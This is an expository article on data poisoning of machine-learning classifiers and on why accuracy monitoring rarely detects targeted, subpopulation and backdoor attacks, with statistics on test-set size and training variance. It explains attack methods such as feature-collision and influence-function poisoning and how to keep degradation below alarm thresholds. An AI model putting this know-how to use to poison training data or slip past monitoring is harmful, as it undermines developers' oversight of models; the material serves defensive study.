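# Training-data attacks that leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged, and the limits of detecting them by accuracy

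## Data poisoning, accuracy and the ordinary ways of monitoring a model

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. The attacker adds or edits some of the training examples, and the developer's own training procedure then produces the changed behavior, without the attacker breaking into the finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2e2025, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers developed one against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

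Some poisoned models are worse at everything, and anyone who measures their performance can see it. Others fail only on a single input or one type of input. The people who run a model often judge it by its overall accuracy, so it matters whether a narrow failure would noticeably lower it.

### How a classifier learns and how developers score it

To build a spam filter, a developer might collect 50,000 emails, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate". The filter is a formula with many adjustable numbers that takes the text of an email and returns one of the two labels. A training program runs the emails through the formula, compares its answers with the labels, and computes the loss, a quantity that grows as the answers get worse. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. The filter learns to associate the words "free prize" with spam because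 most of the examples containing them are labeled "spam", not because anyone wrote a rule. If somebody changes enough of those examples, the association changes too.

A filter could do well on the 50,000 training emails by memorising them, which wouldn't help it classify new ones. So before training, the developer sets aside another 2,000 labelled emails, the held-out test set, and uses them only for scoring. Suppose 800 of these are spam and 1,200 are legitimate, and the filter catches 760 of the spam emails and wrongly flags 20 of the legitimate ones. It gets 760 + 1,180 = 1,940 of the 2,000 right, so its overall accuracy, the share of test examples it classifies correctly, is 97.0%.

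Developers usually also check precision, recall and the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are spam (760 of 780, or 97.4%). Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches (760 of 800, or 95%). The F1 score combines the two in one number. But all of these figures are calculated from the same 2,000 answers, so they aren't affected by how the filter handles an email unlike any of the 2,000 tested.

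### What an attacker can aim for

In availability poisoning, the attacker aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, for example, researchers created spam messages containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on them began to flag legitimate messages.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want an email filter to let through one fraudulent invoice they plan to send next month. The filter can classify every other message as it did before.

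Subpopulation poisoning makes a model fail on a whole class or group, such as all mail from one small credit union. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under targeted poisoning, but the two are worth separating because a test set may well contain a few messages from the credit union, but will almost never contain a single targeted message such as next month's invoice.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. In a spam filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the footer that makes the filter pass any message, however obviously it is spam. The attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. Spammers already control some of the inputs because they write their own emails. An ordinary test set contains the trigger only by coincidence, so a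 score on that set measures how the filter behaves when the backdoor is inactive.

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) express availability poisoning and targeted poisoning in the same notation. Let L(V) be the model's loss on V, a set of clean examples not used in training. In availability poisoning, the attacker changes the training data to make L(V) as large as possible after the victim trains on it normally. In one formulation of targeted poisoning, the attacker instead minimises L(V) + L(T), where T contains the target inputs with the labels that the attacker wants them to receive. The developer also wants L(V) to be small, so preserving accuracy can be an explicit part of a targeted attacker's objective.

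Clean-label poisoning, which can serve any of these aims, alters training examples but leaves each one with a label that a human checker would accept. For example, a spam email correctly labeled "spam" can be worded to shift the filter in the direction the attacker wants. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), this is harder with text than with images, because attackers can limit their changes to an image to a few faint pixels, but small edits to a sentence tend to change its meaning.

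Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targeted inputs, on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The meaning of the rate depends on what is being counted. For a backdoor in a message filter, a 90% success rate usually means that one poisoned filter passes nine in ten messages containing the trigger. For targeted poisoning, it may mean that the researchers ran many separate attacks, each with its own target, and nine in ten worked. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that such figures are typically averages over randomly chosen test samples, and so obscure how much harder some targets are than others. In both cases the researcher knows which inputs to try, but a developer with an ordinary test set does not.

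### Who can alter the data

Few developers produce all of their own training data. Collecting and labelling it is slow and expensive, so many organisations, as Cinà and colleagues point out, take it from outside sources they cannot vouch for. An attacker's options depend on which part of this supply chain they can access.

People who contribute public data control its content but often not its labels. Anyone can send an email that ends up in a spam filter's training set, but the label comes from someone or something else, such as recipients who press a "report spam" button. Someone who runs both the sending and receiving accounts controls both the content and the label. In malware detection, outsiders submit files and antivirus tools label them. Much of the training content for the large language models behind chatbots comes from web pages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker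 could buy a lapsed web domain that a published dataset still points to and put new material there. These models also learn from the ratings of large numbers of people, any of whom could rate dishonestly.

Labelling contractors, by contrast, choose labels for content that somebody else supplied. According to Vassilev and colleagues, control over labels makes targeted poisoning simple, since a handful of mislabelled examples can be enough, but degrading a model's general performance this way may take a large percentage of the training set. This is a problem for anyone who relies on accuracy, because the targeted attack, which changes overall accuracy little, is also the easier one. Cinà and colleagues consider it unclear whether availability poisoning can seriously damage deep neural networks in practical settings, given how much of the data the known attacks must alter.

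An insider with write access to the company's data can change the content and labels of messages, and can also change the test set. Outsiders sometimes contaminate the test set unintentionally. If the developer collects all the mail before splitting it into training and test sets, some poisoned messages end up in the test set with their false labels, and the filter is marked correct whenever it predicts those labels. Having a test set known to be clean is therefore an additional assumption, and Cinà and colleagues list it among those on which defences differ.

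A developer may pay another company to train a model. That company, or someone inside it, then controls everything except the developer's own validation data.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, though they list documented cases.

### What standard monitoring consists of

The first check comes before release. The developer scores the new filter on the held-out test set and ships it only if accuracy reaches a set threshold, perhaps 96%. This test helps against crude attacks. Cinà and colleagues argue that a dishonest training company could not get away with ordinary availability poisoning, because the customer would measure the model's accuracy, see that it was poor and reject the model. The company must therefore keep accuracy high when it plants a backdoor, and a customer who tests only accuracy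 will accept the backdoored model.

Developers also compare a new version with the one it replaces. If last month's filter scored 97.2% and this month's scores 97.0%, somebody may ask why. But isolating the effect of poisoning requires comparing the filter with the clean model, the model that the same training procedure would have produced from unaltered data. A researcher can train both, but a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no clean model. Last month's version is a poor substitute because it learned from different mail and may already have been poisoned.

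After the filter is released, its operators can plot its behaviour on dashboards and set thresholds that trigger an alert when a figure moves too far. Official guidance encourages this monitoring. The UK's code of practice on AI security includes repeat evaluations of released models, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* describes continuous monitoring of logs, model performance and user actions under the same code. In the United States, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, calls for stronger monitoring and threat detection in *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the notice that accompanied federal guidance on AI data security. Under the UK code, developers should also record the web address and time at which they obtained public training data. This measure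 is aimed directly at poisoning and does not involve accuracy.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Accuracy belongs to functionality, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended, while security against attack is a separate category. A team that treats steady accuracy as evidence that nobody has tampered with its model is therefore using a functionality measurement to answer a security question.

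Accuracy is hard to track after release, even as a measure of functionality, because live data does not come with correct labels as a test set does. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that these labels are often late, costly or unavailable. Users of a spam filter supply some labels by complaining, but they rarely complain about a legitimate message they never saw. Workshop participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Others raised the cost of monitoring, and one found it unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly. The only barrier that Rao and colleagues list as specific to security monitoring is deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, not poisoning. Their work focuses on generative AI and collects expert views without counting how many organisations have these problems,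 so it is better evidence that monitoring has these weak points than of how common they are.

### What the NIST taxonomy claims about detection

Vassilev and colleagues write that availability attacks are "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics", and they name precision, recall, accuracy and F1 among these. Their reason is that such attacks cause a large degradation. The reasoning would not cover an attacker who was content with a small one. They also think it less desirable to discover the problem at testing or deployment than to prevent it during training. (One early preventive method, RONI, uses accuracy itself to decide which training examples to discard.)

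Targeted and backdoor attacks, by contrast, violate the model's integrity "on a small set of target samples". The NIST taxonomy lists countermeasures for each, and neither list includes monitoring performance metrics, though the taxonomy does not state that accuracy is useless against these attacks. It describes targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, data cleaning, records of where data came from, and a privacy technique that can itself lower accuracy. It lists many more options for backdoors, including searching the training data for outliers, trying to reconstruct the trigger, and inspecting the trained model. Most of these were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues say that cleaning the data works less well against stealthy attacks. The taxonomy distinguishes both types of attack from availability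 poisoning but gives no figures for how far accuracy falls in any of them.

### The claim in two parts

The usual claim about these attacks is that they escape standard monitoring. It runs together two statements.

A data-poisoning attack can succeed without noticeably changing a model's overall accuracy. Researchers can test this by training a clean model and a poisoned one, scoring both on the same test set, and measuring the attack success rate separately. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* describes targeted attacks as causing no significant loss of performance and "hence harder to detect".

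The second is that when accuracy falls visibly, by a few percent, people will ignore it. Evidence for this has to come from the people who run models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows why the two need to be considered separately. With backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits, accuracy moved by at most 1.15 percentage points. With pictures of clothing, one model lost 3.3 points when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% throughout, and the paper concludes that a clean test set is not enough to detect such attacks. That may be fair for the digits, but for the model that lost 3.3 points it depends on whether anyone would have investigated the loss, which the experiment did not test. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) likewise uses the phrase "complete stealth" for an attack on a vehicle classifier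 whose accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.4% at the highest rate of poisoning.

There is reason to expect teams to ignore small drops in accuracy, because accuracy also falls for causes other than an attack, above all data drift, the change over time in a model's inputs. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary of the American guidance by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that drift can lower accuracy gradually and obscure early warnings of failure. A team that sees its spam filter go from 97% to 95% may well blame a change in the spam. But the same drop raises the number of errors on the test set from 60 to 100, and a team that plots errors might take it more seriously. Finding out what teams actually do would require the thresholds they set, the alerts they received and a record of how they responded.

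## How much overall accuracy can change, and when a drop can be told from chance

An attack lowers overall accuracy only if it changes predictions on examples in the test set. Anyone can therefore work out how far the score can fall by counting the test examples the attack could affect, without training a model. Telling that fall from ordinary noise is harder, and depends on the size of the test set, how much the score varies when nothing is wrong, and whether the developer has a suitable baseline.

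### Accuracy as a weighted sum

The spam filter described earlier correctly classified 95% of the spam in its test set and 98.3% of the legitimate mail. Spam made up 40% of the test set, so overall accuracy was 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 98.3% = 97%. The same sum works however a developer divides the test set, as long as each example belongs to exactly one group. If w is a group's share of the test set and Δa is the change in the model's accuracy on that group, the change in overall accuracy is

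ΔA = w₁Δa₁ + w₂Δa₂ + w₃Δa₃ + …

with one term for each group. The weights reflect only how many examples of each kind the developer collected. A fraudulent invoice counts for exactly as much as a newsletter, even if it could cost somebody a million dollars.

In targeted poisoning, the group may be a single input. If that input is in a test set of 10,000 inputs, turning its correct answer into a wrong one lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. This loss doesn't appear if the target isn't in the test set, as with an invoice that will arrive next month.

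Subpopulation poisoning can lower overall accuracy more, but only by a limited amount. The model's accuracy on a group can't fall below zero, so if its other predictions stay the same, overall accuracy falls by at most the group's share of the test set times the model's former accuracy on that group. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 test emails come from the small credit union in the earlier example, and the clean filter classifies 19 of them correctly. If the poisoned filter gets all 20 wrong, overall accuracy falls by 1% × 95% = 0.95 points, from 97% to 96.05%. This is still just above a release threshold of 96%, even though the filter is now useless for the credit union's mail.

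The maximum drop in overall accuracy is much larger when the attacked class is common. With ten classes of equal size and 95% accuracy on each, ruining one class lowers overall accuracy by 9.5 points, which any developer who looks at the score will notice. With 1,000 equal classes, it lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. *Poisoned Acoustics* states a version of this bound but uses the class's share of the training data, which is correct only if the test set has the same proportions. The inputs the model receives after release may also have different proportions from the test set. A customer who gets a tenth of their mail from the credit union would see roughly ten times the drop that the developer measured.

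The assumption that everything else stays the same often fails. A filter trained to flag the credit union's mail may also start flagging genuine mail from other banks, which lowers overall accuracy further. Side effects can also raise accuracy. If an attacker trains the filter to pass anything that appears to come from the credit union, the filter will stop wrongly flagging the credit union's genuine messages, which partly offsets the new errors.

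An ordinary test set normally contains no inputs with the trigger, so a backdoor can work every time without lowering the model's score. If a backdoored model scores lower than a clean one on such a test set, the drop must come from ordinary inputs, either because the poisoned data had side effects on them or because the two training runs differed by chance.

A drop in accuracy also gives a minimum number of changed predictions. If accuracy on 10,000 inputs falls by three points, the model gets 300 fewer right, so at least 300 predictions switched from right to wrong. If 800 switched from right to wrong and 500 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by the same three points, but 1,300 predictions would have changed. An attack that lowers accuracy by a few percent has therefore changed many predictions, even if the attacker meant to change only one. The clothing classifier that lost 3.3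 points to a backdoor made at least 330 new errors for every 10,000 ordinary images. Accuracy can also stay exactly the same while many predictions change, as when 500 switch in each direction.

Researchers sometimes report a ratio instead of a difference. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a targeted attack called StingRay, defines the performance drop ratio (PDR) as the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. They chose a ratio because the owner of a very accurate classifier would become suspicious after a smaller drop. But the same PDR can correspond to very different percentage increases in errors. At a PDR of 0.97, a filter that was 97% accurate falls to 94.1%, and its errors on 2,000 emails almost double, from 60 to 118. A filter that was 70% accurate falls to 67.9%, and its errors rise by 7%, from 600 to 642.

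### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

The developer's 2,000 test emails are a sample of the mail that the filter might receive. Another 2,000 would have produced a slightly different score. The filter's true accuracy is the share it would classify correctly over all mail of this kind, and the developer can only estimate it. If a model scores p on n independent examples, the standard error of that score is

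√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 97% on 2,000 emails, the standard error is 0.38 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the developer can reasonably say that the filter's true accuracy is between 96.3% and 97.7%. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many emails.

This formula treats the number of errors like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked it on three classification tasks. They repeatedly drew new training samples from a dataset, retrained the model and scored it on the examples left out of each sample. The scores varied about as much as the formula predicts.

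The standard error comes out too small when test examples come in related groups but the calculation treats them as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined language-model tests in which several questions refer to the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points after allowing for this grouping and 0.44 points without it. Spam test sets have the same problem because spam arrives in campaigns of nearly identical messages. A developer who ignores the grouping will mistake some chance fluctuations for real changes.

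Comparing two scores adds the uncertainty of both. Suppose a developer scores the clean model on one test set and the poisoned model on another, independent one of the same size. The number of examples needed in each set is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/δ²

where p₀ and p₁ are the true accuracies of the clean and poisoned models and δ is the difference between them. The value of z₁ sets the rate of false alarms. At a one-sided significance level of 5%, a model that has not got worse sets off the alarm one time in 20, and z₁ is 1.645. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real drop of size δ. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842.

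| Fall in true accuracy | Examples needed in each test set |
|---|---|
| 90% to 87% | about 1,400 |
| 90% to 89% | about 11,600 |
| 90% to 89.9% | about 1.1 million |
| 97% to 95% | about 1,200 |
| 97.2% to 97.0% | about 87,000 |

The required number of examples grows in proportion to 1/δ², so detecting a drop a tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many. A test set of 2,000 emails is large enough to detect a fall from 97% to 95%, but far too small to detect a month-to-month change from 97.2% to 97.0%. Detecting a change of 0.01 percentage points, the effect of one flipped prediction in 10,000, would take more than 100 million examples in each set.

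Many tests of language models are small by these standards. HumanEval, one of Miller's examples, has 164 programming problems. A score of 85% on it has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a three-point fall between two versions of a model could easily be chance. Language models also give different answers to the same question, which adds noise. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

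### Comparing two models on the same examples

If the developer has both models, testing them on the same emails makes a drop in accuracy easier to tell from chance than the calculation above implies. Some emails are easy for any filter and others are hard, so an unusually hard batch lowers both scores, and its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses this. Suppose a clean model gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and a poisoned model gets 8,900 right. Both are right on 8,700 images and both are wrong on 800. Of the remaining 500, only the clean model is right on 300 and only the poisoned model is right on 200. The other 9,500 images give no information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out in explaining the test. If the models were equally good,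 each of the 500 images would be equally likely to favour either one.

The test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), where b is the number of images that only the clean model gets right and c is the number that only the poisoned model gets right. Here it is 100/√500 = 4.5. A fair coin tossed 500 times would produce 300 or more heads less than once in 100,000 attempts. If the two models had instead scored 90% and 89% on separate sets of 10,000 images, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100 times. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two models, following earlier work by Thomas Dietterich, who preferred it to comparing two proportions.

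How much the pairing helps depends on how often the models differ in correctness. If they do so on a share ψ of inputs, the number of examples needed is

n = (z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − δ²))²/δ²

according to a formula from 1987 that Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use for testing retrained models. With the same 5% significance and 80% power as before, detecting a one-point drop takes about 3,100 examples if the models differ on 5% of inputs, and about 6,200 if they differ on 10%. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 89% whose errors had nothing to do with each other would differ on 18.8% of inputs. At that rate the formula gives 11,600, the same as for two separate test sets, so all of the saving comes from the models making the same mistakes.

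Even paired tests are often too small in practice. Sadeghian and colleagues designed a system that tries out each retrained model on live inputs before it replaces the old one. Its last stage uses 600 labelled examples. They calculate that the smallest difference this can reliably detect is between 1.7 and 3.4 points, depending on how often the models differ, even with a false-alarm rate of about 16% instead of 5%. Detecting a one-point difference would take thousands of examples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which McNemar's test had about a 25% chance of detecting the difference between two classifiers with 500 test examples, and nearly 80% with 2,000.

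### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test can establish that two models differ in accuracy, but not that the training data caused the difference, because training itself involves chance. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with different seeds produce different models even on identical, clean data.

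Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. A researcher who compared only those two runs would find a highly significant difference, even though both models were trained on the same clean data. The difference looks significant because the two runs were picked as the extremes of 60,000.

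The runs with the highest test accuracy were mostly lucky. Jordan divided the test images into two halves and found that the best quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other. Across runs, errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, one test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, a run would get both right 21.97% of the time, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Jordan then subtracted the variation that independent errors would cause and estimated that true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points.

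Run-to-run variation can mean variation in the score on a particular test set or variation in true accuracy. A developer who always tests on the same 10,000 images will see scores differ by a tenth or two of a percentage point between clean runs, even though the models are almost equally good at classifying new images.

For classifiers with two classes, Jordan approximates the variance in test accuracy between runs as the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. This assumes that true accuracy hardly varies between runs and that the runs are well calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of them call a set of messages spam, about 30% of those messages are spam. The approximation closely fitted 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10. For the spam filter, with a 3% error rate and 2,000 test emails, it gives a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points, or five or six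 emails. Two clean runs would typically differ by about 0.4 points. A change from 97.2% to 97.0% is smaller than that, while a change from 97% to 95% is about five times as large.

Individual predictions change far more between runs than overall accuracy does. Jordan's figures imply that two clean runs differ in correctness on about 420 of the 10,000 test images, roughly half in each direction. Researchers call this prediction churn, and it makes a targeted attack much harder to find. If the attacker's target were in the test set, a developer who compared a clean and a poisoned model image by image would find it among about 210 others that had gone from right to wrong by chance. Averaging over many runs would reveal a loss of one image in 10,000, but by the same reasoning as before, it would take about 2,700 clean runs and 2,700 poisoned ones.

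Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights produces as much churn as changing everything. Jordan repeated their experiment and confirmed the result, though it depended on how long training lasted. Altering a few training examples would presumably disturb training at least as much.

Some training is less stable than Jordan's main example. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analyses public collections of models that differ only in their seeds. One collection contains 1,000 copies of a smaller, much less accurate CIFAR-10 network. The others contain copies of BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks by further training (fine-tuning).

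| Model and task | Runs | Standard deviation of the score on a fixed test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on CIFAR-10, 94.4% accurate | 60,000 | 0.15 points | 0.033 points | Jordan |
| Smaller network on CIFAR-10, 48.7% accurate | 1,000 | 1.36 points | not estimated | Knopov and Shvai |
| BERT-base, recognising paraphrases | 1,000 | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | Jordan |
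| BERT-large, recognising paraphrases | 1,000 | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | Jordan |
| BERT-base, inference between sentences (MNLI) | 25 | 0.21 points | not estimated | Knopov and Shvai |
| BERT-base, positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 25 | 0.49 points | not estimated | Knopov and Shvai |
| BERT-base, inference with little data (RTE) | 25 | 6.1 points | not estimated | Knopov and Shvai |

Nearly all of the variation between clean runs of BERT-large is in true accuracy, so some clean runs really are worse than others. Two clean runs would typically differ by around three points, and with a large enough test set McNemar's test would correctly detect the difference. A developer who assumed that any significant difference meant altered data would then be wrong. For Jordan's CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, a three-point drop is about 15 times the typical difference between two clean runs,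 so chance in training is not a plausible explanation.

*Poisoned Acoustics* claims that a 2.9-point drop in accuracy is smaller than the variation between training runs, but doesn't measure that variation. A drop that size would be within the normal variation for a fine-tuned BERT-large but far outside it for Jordan's CIFAR-10 network. Without repeated clean runs of the paper's vehicle classifier, we can't tell whether its accuracy varies enough to explain the drop.

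Sampling error and variation between runs are different, and neither is always larger. On SST-2, Knopov and Shvai found that the sampling variance was 3.6 times the variance between runs, because all 25 models classified the same 82% of sentences correctly. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that when fine-tuning a language model, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote. In such a case, a developer who quotes only the sampling error would badly underestimate the noise.

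Researchers who study poisoning can account for variation between runs by training many clean and many poisoned models, but a developer who has trained only one model can't. In simulations based on five real tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing one run of each method showed a difference that wasn't there about 10% of the time and missed a meaningful one about 75% of the time. With enough runs, a researcher can detect an average effect much smaller than the variation between runs. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports a loss of 0.445 points that was a third of the standard deviation between runs, yet was statistically distinguishable from zero because the runs were compared in matched pairs.

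A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that an attack leaves accuracy unchanged, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing a margin in advance, such as one point, and testing whether the difference lies inside it. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good methods are within one point of each other, a researcher would need about five runs of each on SST-2, 33 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 636 on RTE. Many claims that poisoning has no effect on accuracy are based on far fewer runs. *Poisoned Acoustics*, for instance, used three seeds at each poisoning rate.

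### Working without a clean model

All of these calculations compare a poisoned model with a clean one, which a developer who suspects poisoning usually doesn't have. The previous version may be poisoned too. If the altered examples were there from the start, the accuracy record shows no drop. For example, the filter would have scored 96% in every version, when clean training data would have given 97%.

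A developer could instead check part of the training data by hand and train a reference model only on that part, but a model trained on less data is usually less accurate. When Jordan removed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, average accuracy fell from 94.4% to about 87.5%. A reference model trained on a checked fifth of the data would therefore score about seven points too low, far more than the effect the developer is looking for.

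Accuracy on live data can also change for reasons unrelated to an attack. In the simplest case, only the weights in the weighted sum change. If spam rises from 40% to 60% of incoming mail, the same filter's overall accuracy falls from 97% to 96.3%, even though its accuracy on spam and on legitimate mail stays the same. The relationship between inputs and labels can also change, for example when spammers adopt the wording of ordinary delivery notices. Clean models also differ more from one another on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that their true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects.

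Sadeghian and colleagues note that a monitor that tracks only the error rate can fail to distinguish faulty data from a real change in the world. The developer should retrain on recent data if the world has changed, but not if that data is faulty, because the model would learn the fault. They consider accidental faults, such as a change of units in part of a data feed, but poisoned data poses the same problem. Because labels arrive late, the developer may have retrained on the bad data before any accuracy figure shows a problem.

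Their experiments suggest why an operator might retrain anyway. They compared several policies on 13 streams of data, counting correct predictions and subtracting a penalty for each retraining, alert or return to an earlier model. When the penalty for retraining equaled the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage for new models, and with it the ability to go back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. A team judged on average accuracy therefore has little reason to be cautious. This doesn't mean that caution is a mistake, because the scoring didn't include the harm from a successful attack.

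Repeated checking creates false alarms. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks are independent, and a daily test would produce about 18 a year on average. The developer can require stronger evidence each time, but keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5% with monthly tests would roughly double the number of examples needed to detect a fall from 90% to 89%, from 11,600 per test set to about 22,800. The developer could instead tolerate the false alarms, but would risk getting used to ignoring alarms. An attacker could also spread a three-point loss over ten months, so that each version is only 0.3 points worse than the last.

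With a clean model for comparison and 10,000 test examples, a developer whose training runs are as stable as Jordan's could be confident that a three-point drop was real, and could often detect a half-point drop. A three-point drop would mean about 300 more errors than the clean model made, but the developer could not tell from accuracy alone whether an attacker, a careless labelling contractor or a fault in the data feed had caused them.

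## Experiments that change one chosen prediction

An attack that changed only its target would cause at most one new error on a test set. In experiments that measured the side effects of targeted attacks, the average drop in accuracy ranged from about two test images in 1,100 to about 230 in 10,000.

### How one prediction can change by itself

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own label, and the border between regions is called the decision boundary. To change the label of one input, an attacker has to move the boundary past it. If the boundary is a straight line, as in a very simple model, moving it past one point usually moves it past others too, which makes the attack hard to hide. A neural network can bend its boundary around a small area. In the spam filter, a few training emails that resemble the attacker's invoice and carry the label "legitimate"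 can shift the boundary so that the invoice falls in the legitimate region, while a newsletter that looks nothing like it keeps its label.

This is possible because a large network with more adjustable numbers than training examples can usually fit all of the examples, including a few odd ones. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that the bluntest attack would be to add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label, so that the network learns it like any other example.

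But spare capacity alone doesn't guarantee that a poisoned network stays accurate on new inputs, because a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on them. Suciu and colleagues suggest that poisoning may make a network memorise the target while it still generalises to other inputs, but they left a rigorous test to later work.

An attacker who controls content but not labels can't add a mislabelled target. In the clean-label attacks described below, the attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled images, chosen so that training on them changes the network's answer for the target.

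### Retraining only the last layer

Developers with little data often start from a network someone else has trained on a million or more images. They freeze every layer except the last, which they retrain for their own task. The frozen layers convert each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a flat boundary through the space of features.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked a network of this kind. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one test example would change if a training example counted for slightly more, or were slightly different, without retraining the model. If an attacker replaces a training image z with an altered version z′, the loss on the target changes by approximately

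−(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)].

Here n is the number of training examples, and L(t) is the loss on the target t with its correct label. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each adjustable number increases, and ᵀ means the lists are multiplied together and summed. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction the adjustable numbers can move. The attacker wants to make the expression as large as possible while keeping the change to the image imperceptible.

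The term H⁻¹ helps explain why the other predictions can stay nearly unchanged. It is largest in directions where changing the model's parameters barely raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so an altered image can move the parameters a long way in such a direction with little effect on that loss.

Koh and Liang retrained the last layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish using 900 training images of each. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They attacked each of the 591 separately, and altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction for 57% of them. Altering two images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They didn't report overall accuracy after the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the other predictions. In another test, they targeted 30 photographs of Koh's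 dog at once, and altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them. They expected such attacks to become harder as training sets grow.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the same network and the same task, and did measure accuracy. Their method is called feature collision. The poisoned image p is the image x that minimises

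‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target, b is an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants the target to receive, and f(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers compute for x. The double bars measure distance. The first term is small when the network's features for x are close to those for the target, and the second is small when x looks like b to a person. The number β sets the balance between them. A human checker sees a dog and labels it "dog", but its features are almost the same as those of the target fish. When the last layer learns to call this image a dog, the boundary moves and the fish usually ends up on the dog side too.

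Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target and one poisoned image added to the training set. It succeeded every time. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points and at most 0.4 points, or about two and four additional errors on the 1,099 test images. If the target was one of the test images, it accounts for one of these errors. The standard error of a 99.5% score on so few images is 0.21 points, so a developer who looked only at the score would have no reason to suspect anything.

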